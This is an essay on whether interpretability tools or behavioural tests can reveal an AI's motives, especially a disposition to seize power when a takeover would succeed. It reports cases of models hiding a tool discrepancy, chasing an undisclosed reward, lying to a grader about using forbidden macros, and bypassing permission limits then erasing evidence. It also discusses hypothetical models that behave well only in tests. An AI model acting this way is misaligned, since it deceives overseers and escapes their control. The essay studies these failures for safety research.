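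In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to study an odd response from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, and that they outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer beforehand and kept to it.

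This still leaves the question of why the model kept quiet about the tool, which is closer to a question about motives.

### Models that put activations into words

Since 2024, researchers have been training language models to describe what is in another model's activations, at first only for narrow tasks. An Activation Oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced in its general-purpose form, is a further-trained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* taken from the original model to the oracle's own activation *h*, after rescaling it to the same length:

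*h* → *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

The oracle then outputs an answer in ordinary language. It learns from about a million example questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive, what instructions a model has received, or which words come just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining internals. But oracles are often wrong and don't indicate uncertainty, and an answer doesn't show the mechanism behind it. *Activation Oracles* itself describes them as a kind of "black-box interpretability". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, in which case somebody reading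 the transcript could do just as well.

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs no questions with known answers. It consists of two models. One turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the average squared error, |*h* − *ĥ*|², as small as possible, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report

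fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the activations)

This is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

That goal doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable mainly because the two models first learn from summaries that another language model wrote. The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself. They couldn't check claims that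 the model has a suspicion or an intention in this way.

In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, not in the words before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, and they could not have reached it from any behavioural test they ran, but it depends on the timing of a few phrases, and the tool that generates the descriptions often produces made-up content.

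They also test descriptions by changing some of the words, having the second model convert both versions into activations, and steering the original model with the difference. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a note in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with that edit made the model give odd numbers much more often, and worked better than steering in a random direction.

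This comes close to reading a motive in a leading model, since the model's choice seems to depend on what it expects will be rewarded. But removing the note has the same effect, because without it the model always gives an odd number. The internal experiment adds evidence that the model represents the reward in an identifiable place and that this representation affects its choice. Such edits don't always work. When the researchers tried to change the planned ending of a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded about half the time.

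### Targets and plans in game-playing networks

Researchers have found clearer signs of goals in networks that play simple games. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so an agent that wanted the cheese and one that wanted the corner would have done equally well. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

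Mini and colleagues first studied only the agent's behaviour. They recorded which way it went at the square where the two routes parted, in about 5,000 mazes. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and that square, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The researchers then examined 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high at the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers replaced their contents with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one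 of the 32,768 activations often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

Their control was only partial. On a measure of how likely the agent was to walk straight to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found. The edited agent also did not always go to its new target, just as the original did not always go to the cheese. Knowing where the network stores the position of the cheese isn't enough to predict whether the agent will prefer it to the corner. Mini and colleagues used their three distances to predict that.

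In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, an agent has to plan ahead because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Sokoban agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They took the labels from the agent's later moves. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that they were detecting the agent's plan rather than computing the solution themselves. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the plan they decoded from its activations improved.

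They then used the probes' weights to steer the agent. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added vectors meant to make the agent plan to take the long route, which it normally avoids. When they intervened on the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

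*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar agent in more detail and finds that the plan is visible without a probe in 59 of the network's 96 channels. Erasing what those channels carried over from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The weights connecting the channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can form.

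Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to get the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They still couldn't say what 21 of the channels do.

A plan is not quite a motive. In Sokoban, the rules fix the aim, and the plan shows only how the agent means to achieve it. Reading an AI's plan to seize power would provide a very valuable warning, but the AI may not form such a plan until it believes it has the option of seizing power. To know beforehand, developers would need to find whatever would lead the AI to form that plan.

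### Directions for character traits

Character traits are closer to what these developers are looking for, because they are supposed to persist from one situation to the next. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a language model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). To find one, researchers compare activations when the model shows the trait with activations when it doesn't:

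*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

They can then measure how far any activation lies along *v*, or steer the model with it.

Persona vectors can help predict how training will change a model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far different sets of training examples push a model's activations along the "evil" direction. Training on examples that pushed further consistently produced a model that showed more of the trait. Examples written in the voice of an evil character, for instance, pushed the activations further and produced more of the trait than examples of incorrect advice did. The method can therefore forecast the behaviour of a model that hasn't been trained yet, although the researchers needed behaviour both to define the trait and to check the result.

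The directions also seem to form early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows four traits through the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. Vectors taken from early in pretraining, when the model is only learning to continue text, still steered the finished assistant.

How well such a direction measures what its name suggests is another matter. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares the answers of an original model with those of retrained versions. For each trait direction *v*, it calculates

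shift = (average of *a*(new answer) · *v* − *a*(original answer) · *v*)/(standard deviation of *a*(original answer) · *v*)

One version, which had been fine-tuned on human data, shifted by 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite", 2.1 towards "apathetic" and 1.5 towards "evil". Other versions stayed within about 0.3 on every trait. But *a* in this formula is always the original model's activation as it reads each version's answers, so the numbers measure the retrained model's behaviour even though they come from the original model's internals.

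The same study tested whether the opposite of the "sycophantic" direction could separate answers that push back against the user from answers that don't. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A scheming AI would pose an even harder problem, because an "evil" direction built from openly evil answers may not register in an AI that is being polite and helpful for bad reasons.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

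Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before answering. This text is an output, but it also serves as input, because a language model produces each word from all the text so far. If the model needs the earlier steps to reach its answer, the text is also part of the mechanism, like the figures a person writes down during long division.

Whether a model needs written reasoning steps depends on the task. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answer mathematics problems immediately with just a number. Any intermediate steps then had to happen in its activations, where someone reading the text could not see them. A model that can solve a problem this way may write a chain of thought that has little to do with how it got the answer. Researchers can test for this by altering the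 written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Recent evidence suggests that what models write about their reasons is informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports experiments in which a model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model used the explanation to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. A model's own explanations also had an advantage over those of outside observers, which suggests they contain information that outside observers can't get.

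A model's written reasoning does not always reveal why it behaves as it does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. In models that write out their reasoning, the system found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from that reasoning, and some cases where the reasoning was misleading.

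During training, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shorthand that expands into longer code) in a programming task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to the natural language autoencoder, the model was thinking about how to mislead its grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model's written output didn't mention any such thinking.

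### How far the tools reach in late 2026

No one has an account of a leading language model comparable to the one for the adding network. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in November 2026, say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suited to the most serious failures that behavioural methods miss. Developers nevertheless examine models' internals before release, and Bazzani and Mossing describe natural language autoencoders as common in these audits. Anthropic's researchers used them on Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one.

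These tools have been most useful for suggesting explanations that people can then check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. This led researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another investigation, an early version of Mythos Preview bypassed a limit on its permissions and then removed the evidence. Investigators already knew about this behaviour, and the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

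The descriptions can also contain things that a model is unable to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a writer, such as their native language. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writer's text. But describing every word of a long transcript takes too much computation. With more training, the activations could be rebuilt more accurately from the descriptions, but the descriptions became less informative about some things, including how the model solved mathematics problems. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training reduced the number of false claims, but mostly by making the descriptions vague. Adding the reward only at the end worked better.

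The results most relevant to predicting what an AI would do in a new situation are less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI forecaster a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some forecasters could also use an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the forecasts for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The tools changed individual predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. Their outputs usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. When a change did affect the model's behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

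Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tried to tell from descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped. They suggest that a model's activations on one input may hold little information about what it would do on a different one. If so, even an accurate reading of an AI's activations while it does safe work may not show how it would respond to an opportunity to take over. The information would still be in the weights, but researchers would need to understand those weights more in the way Nanda and colleagues understood the adding network.

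Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones. Karvonen and colleagues let forecasters read activations but not alter them, because a forecaster who could alter them might in effect run the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also point out that nobody would need such forecasts in practice, since anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see what happens. But developers can't do that when the test would require giving the model a real option to take over.

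## What behaviour on safe inputs cannot settle

Two AIs could behave identically in every safe test and still make opposite choices when given a chance to take over. A tester who saw only their behaviour in those tests could not tell them apart. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. But the two AIs would have to differ internally, because identical networks compute the same thing from the same input. So one possible difference in principle is that internal evidence could distinguish motives that behaviour on safe inputs cannot.

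### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a harmless example. It describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that sought the coin would therefore have scored the same as one that just ran right.

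The trained agent played well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Moving the coin ruled out one motive but left others: the agent might have been trying to run right or to reach the wall. To distinguish between these, the researchers made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Its network also had a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who looked inside the network and inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the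 wall.

The agent's score could also have misled people. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident, so the first agent's score is weak evidence that it partly wanted the coin. The small difference between the scores may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

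Very little variety in training was enough to change what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it had been placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a cheese maze like the one Mini and colleagues studied, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

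The researchers could learn this because moving a coin does no harm, but an AI's developers can't put a real takeover option in 2% of its training runs.

### Machines that pass any finite test

The mathematician Edward Moore described a general version of the problem in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step a machine receives an input, gives an output and may move to another state. A tester can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but can't open the machine. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment would distinguish the two.

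It is easy to build two machines that behave alike throughout a test and differ afterwards. The first has one state and answers "comply" to every input. The second has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and starts in state 0. At each input it answers "comply" if it is in state 0, 1 or 2 and "defect" if it is in state 3, then moves up one state unless it is already in state 3. The two machines give the same first three answers and differ on the fourth. To comply throughout a test of *k* inputs and defect on the next, the second machine needs *k* + 1 states. Anyone who could inspect those states and the moves between them would see immediately that the machine was counting its inputs.

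Moore's result depends on the tester not knowing how big the machine is. If two machines have at most *n* states each and they differ at all, they differ within 2*n* − 1 inputs. A tester who knew *n*, and could restart the machine as often as necessary, could therefore determine how it behaves on all inputs by trying every sequence of that length. Developers know how big their models are, but this is little help in practice, because even a computer with just 300 bits of memory has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

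Unlike Moore's tester, a developer who is worried about takeover is not free to try every input. Suppose two machines have one state each and two buttons, green and red. Both comply when someone presses green, but on red, one complies and the other defects. A tester who must never press red can't distinguish the machines, even if they know that each has a single state and they press green forever.

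There are also safe inputs that testers can't produce. One of Carlsmith's examples is the news that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody is known to have found. An AI could check any claimed factors with a single multiplication, so testers who don't have the real ones can't fake them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to the testing of language models. Let *E* be a set of tests, θ* the truth about how the model behaves in every situation, and *P*_θ(*D*) the probability of getting test results *D* if hypothesis θ is true. The hypotheses that the tests can't separate from the truth are

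*I*(*E*, θ*) = {θ : *P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ*(*D*) for every possible *D*}

If models can respond to signs that they are in a test, a model that always complies and one that complies only in tests can pass the same tests. Passing then doesn't show which kind of model was tested. Santos-Grueiro concludes that narrowing the possibilities further would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

The theorem assumes that some possible models behave well only in tests. Someone who accepts the theorem can still think that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a model.

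### Many motives behind the same choices

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They describe its wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, no action is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal. Skalse and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same, under several assumptions about how the agent chooses.

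Some of these changes, such as doubling every reward, are harmless because the agent would still make the same choices in every situation. The problem is reward functions that agree on every situation anyone has observed but disagree on others. Suppose an AI puts a value of *t* on finishing its task, 0 on doing nothing, and *p* on having lasting power. In safe tests it always chooses the task over doing nothing, so *t* is greater than 0. But no safe option offers lasting power, so *p* could be anything. Now suppose the AI can gain lasting power by taking over, but only if it abandons the task. It will refuse if *p* is less than *t* and accept if *p* is greater, and the safe tests can't show which it will do.

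This example assumes that the AI is good at getting what it wants. If it might not be, its behaviour reveals even less. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and be bad at chess, or may want to lose and be good at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result about inferring what humans want. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

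*p*(*R*) = π

Here *p* contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. Some of the pairs that fit are very strange:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The agent values doing exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
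- The agent hates doing exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the three strange pairs if we measure simplicity, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Each strange pair is about as simple as any explanation can be, because it needs little more than a description of π. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner reverses those wants when choosing actions. Both results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

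One step of the argument is the conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this, but they argue that it must be true because a full account of human biases would need a great deal of detail, and because people disagree about what counts as rational. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a sensible explanation would have to include the size of each effect.

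None of this depends on observing the agent only on safe inputs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the agent would do in its environment. If that included its response to a chance to take over, a forecaster would have nothing left to predict. The choice between explanations matters when the agent changes. If both chess players became better at getting what they wanted, one would start to win and the other would keep losing. Developers face the same uncertainty when they make an AI more capable.

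Yet people often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Those assumptions may not suit an AI. Looking inside the AI may not remove the need for them either, because a network's weights aren't labelled "reward" and "planner".

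### How far past choices narrow the next one

These results show that behaviour leaves many possibilities open, but they don't show whether those include the ones a forecaster cares about. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could safely conclude about an AI's next choice under rather generous assumptions. They assume that the AI always picks the option it expects to turn out best, that the observer knows what the AI counts as a good outcome, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know the AI's world model, meaning its picture of what causes what.

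In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover, and it is good in 40% of them. The AI has learned that treatment 1 works for 40% of patients and treatment 2 for 60%, so it chooses treatment 2. Then it starts seeing patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. At least two world models fit everything it has done so far:

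| | Recovery rate so far | With the second drug, according to world model 1 | With the second drug, according to world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 2 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first world model would stay with treatment 2, and an AI with the second would switch. The two models make the same predictions for the patients whose blood pressure was good anyway, but different ones for the other 60%, because nobody has ever seen those patients with good blood pressure.

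Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that it will prefer decision *d* to decision *e* in circumstance *z* only if

*P*_d(success and *z*) + *P*_e(failure and *z*) > 1

*P*_d and *P*_e are the probabilities in the original environment when the AI takes each decision. In the medical example, *z* is good blood pressure. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for preferring treatment 2 to treatment 1, and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for the opposite preference. Both are below 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

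Neither probability can be larger than the probability of *z*. The sum can therefore exceed 1 only if *z* was common where the observer watched the AI, occurring more than half the time with at least one of the two decisions. If *z* is a real takeover option, it never occurs in safe tests. Both terms are then zero, so this condition doesn't let the observer rule anything out.

Watching the AI in several environments makes the conclusions stronger, which is a reason to vary the circumstances in tests. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something in its environment has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

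The assumption that the observer knows the AI's goal is the hardest to accept here, since the goal is what the developers are trying to find out. If we drop it without replacing it, we can conclude nothing about the new situation, but a weaker assumption still allows weaker conclusions. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90% of cases where a patient really recovers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the lowest advantage it might see in treatment 2 then drops from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumed connection between the two ideas of health, it drops to −1.

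Bellot and colleagues attribute all this uncertainty to a lack of information about the AI's internal mechanisms, and show that even partial knowledge of causal structure can make the predictions more precise. That supports the idea that looking inside an AI would provide information that its behaviour doesn't. But their bounds are for the worst case, so they allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. A forecaster can also consider how likely each model is.

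### What an internal reading could add

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about an AI. According to hypothesis A, it follows instructions. According to hypothesis B, it follows instructions unless a takeover would succeed. Its developers start out thinking that B has a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Passing a test changes the odds by this rule:

odds of B afterwards = odds of B before × P(pass if B) / P(pass if A)

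The AI is certain to pass every safe test under both hypotheses, so the fraction is 1 and the probability of B is still 5% after a million tests.

The developers also have a detector that reads the AI's internals. It raises an alarm for 80% of the AIs that fit B, and a false alarm for 10% of those that fit A. They use it on this AI and get no alarm. Among 1,000 such AIs, 50 would fit B and 950 would fit A. The detector would miss 10 of the 50 and correctly pass 855 of the 950. So the probability that this AI fits B is 10/865, or about 1.2%. If there had been an alarm, the probability would have been 40/135, or about 30%.

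A fairly mediocre detector has therefore done something that no number of safe tests could do, provided its error rates are right. Measuring those rates is hard because it requires AIs whose motives someone already knows. A 1.2% chance of an irreversible takeover is also still far too high.

The contrast with testing is this stark only because hypothesis B describes an AI that never reveals its motives in safe tests. If such an AI instead failed one safe test in a hundred, at random, while an AI that fitted A never failed, passing about 150 tests would lower the probability of B as much as the clean reading did.

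### Replies on behalf of behavioural science

The 5% is an estimate, and behavioural science can change it. If research on training methods showed that only 1% of AIs trained in this way fit B, the developers would be slightly better off without the detector than they were with it at 5%. CoinRun is an example of how this might work. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from repeated training runs with different random starting points. So someone who knows where the coin was during training can make a good guess about what a new agent will do when the coin moves, without testing that agent or examining its internals.

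But they could learn this only by moving the coin for other agents, and nobody has a collection of AIs that have had real takeover options. Evidence about training also applies to every AI the same process produces. If a few of those AIs fit B, the developers could know how many and still not know whether they have one of them. A detector could give different readings for two AIs with the same kind of training and the same test results.

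Another reply is that behaviour can reveal more about an AI's insides than the candidate suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and an observer can recover that model from the agent's behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less idealised conditions, including ones where the agent can't see everything around it.

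Suppose, for example, that a door opens on 70% of attempts, and an observer wants to know whether an agent has learned this. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals: seeing the door open at least seven times in ten attempts, or seeing it open fewer than seven times. An agent that knows the odds chooses the first, which has a 65% chance. When the observer changes seven to eight, the agent chooses the second, because the chance of eight or more is only 38%. The observer can infer from where the agent switches that it puts the door's chance of opening at around 70%.

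This is consistent with the medical example, where the observer had watched the AI pursue only one goal in one environment. Someone who can give an agent many different goals can learn much more about what it believes. That could matter for takeover, since an AI that fits B acts only when it believes it would succeed. But the method reveals only beliefs, and two AIs with the same beliefs may want different things. It also requires the agent to pursue the goals people give it. An AI that wanted to hide what it knew about its developers' security could choose badly on purpose.

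The last reply is that the gap comes from testing only on safe inputs, not from a limit of behavioural evidence itself. If testers could see what an AI does on every input, they would see what it does when given a chance to take over, which would answer their question. Pressing red once would likewise answer the question about the two-button machines.

Recordings of an AI's activations are subject to the same restriction, since researchers can make them only on inputs they are willing to give it. The restriction doesn't apply to the weights, which researchers can examine without giving the AI any input. Similarly, a complete plan of the two-button machine shows what it would do if someone pressed the red button, without anyone having to press it.

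## What internal evidence cannot settle

The plan of a two-button machine is short enough to read. A large network's weights are also a complete plan, but they consist of billions of numbers. To learn a motive from them, researchers have to summarise them in a short description, such as "it follows instructions", and check it. If several descriptions pass the same checks, researchers still can't tell which motive the network has, just as they can't when several motives fit the same behaviour.

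### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a symbolic algorithm that explains a model's computation in a way people can understand. To test whether a network runs a given algorithm, researchers often use causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, change that part, and check whether the network responds as the algorithm does when they change the variable.

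*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on a task that psychologists set for infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects are the same (*B*₁), whether the last two are the same (*B*₂), and then whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree.

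Now take a small network with four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each of them 0 or 1. Two of its neurons compute

*H*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*H*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are equal when the first two inputs match and unequal when they don't, so together they seem to represent *B*₁. To check, researchers run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and on 1, 0, 0, 0, where only the last pair does. They copy *H*₁ and *H*₂ from the second run into the first and let the network finish. Its input still contains two matching pairs, but the network answers "no", as the algorithm would if someone changed *B*₁ in the same way.

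The general condition is that every such change comes out the same on both sides:

τ(Run(*N*_i)) = Run(*A*_ω(i))

*N*_i is the network after a change *i* to its internals, and ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm *A*. Running the changed network and translating its state with τ must give the same result as running the changed algorithm. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, because two algorithms that always give the same answers can respond differently when their internal values are swapped. Researchers usually report the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

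### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether criteria like this pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

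The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. In a separate search, they took two candidate algorithms and used swaps to look for places in the network where each might run. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

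When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on several tasks at once did reduce the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn a huge number of tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

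These counts overstate the difficulty for a forecaster. Many of the rival explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and a forecaster may not care where the calculation happens. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so all the rivals predict the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying things and make identical predictions. They say someone with a practical aim might accept any explanation that allows accurate prediction or control.

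Rival explanations become a serious problem when they agree on every input anyone has tried but disagree on others. Suppose an AI has an internal value that rises whenever it decides not to exceed its permissions. Researchers might label the value "the humans forbade this" or "the humans would catch this". If the humans would have caught every forbidden action in the safe tests, swapping the value between those tests can't show which label is right. Tracing which earlier parts of the network produce the value might settle the question, but researchers would have to interpret those parts too.

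### When the translation does the work

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the one with *H*₁ and *H*₂, because they tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others studied a network trained to compare pairs. They couldn't find the three-step algorithm by assigning neurons to its variables, but they found it after rotating the coordinates in which they described a layer's activations. Rotation is a mild form of recoding, and it is hard to say how much recoding researchers should allow themselves.

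Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a second circuit for the same task. One of its parts, *D*₁, records whether the first two objects match. Another, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. No single part records whether the last two objects match, but they match exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree, so researchers can define a new variable with that meaning. After this recoding, the circuit meets the formal conditions for running the three-step algorithm, though it is doubtful that we should describe it that way.

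Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without any limit. If researchers may use every reversible recoding of a layer, they can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that does the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a list, as texts do;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can produce every output;
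- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if a layer still contains the whole input, the recoding itself can compute the algorithm's answer and then set the activations so that the network outputs it.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues dropped even the requirement that the network can do the task. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right name is "Anna". The algorithm they tested stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible enough recoding, it matched language models with random weights on 100% of swaps. Those models hadn't learned anything, so a perfect score on swaps doesn't by itself show that a network uses the algorithm.

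This revives an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, by loose enough standards, nearly any physical object counts as running nearly any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also cause one another to change as the program's parts do. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this reply works only with some limit on what counts as a part.

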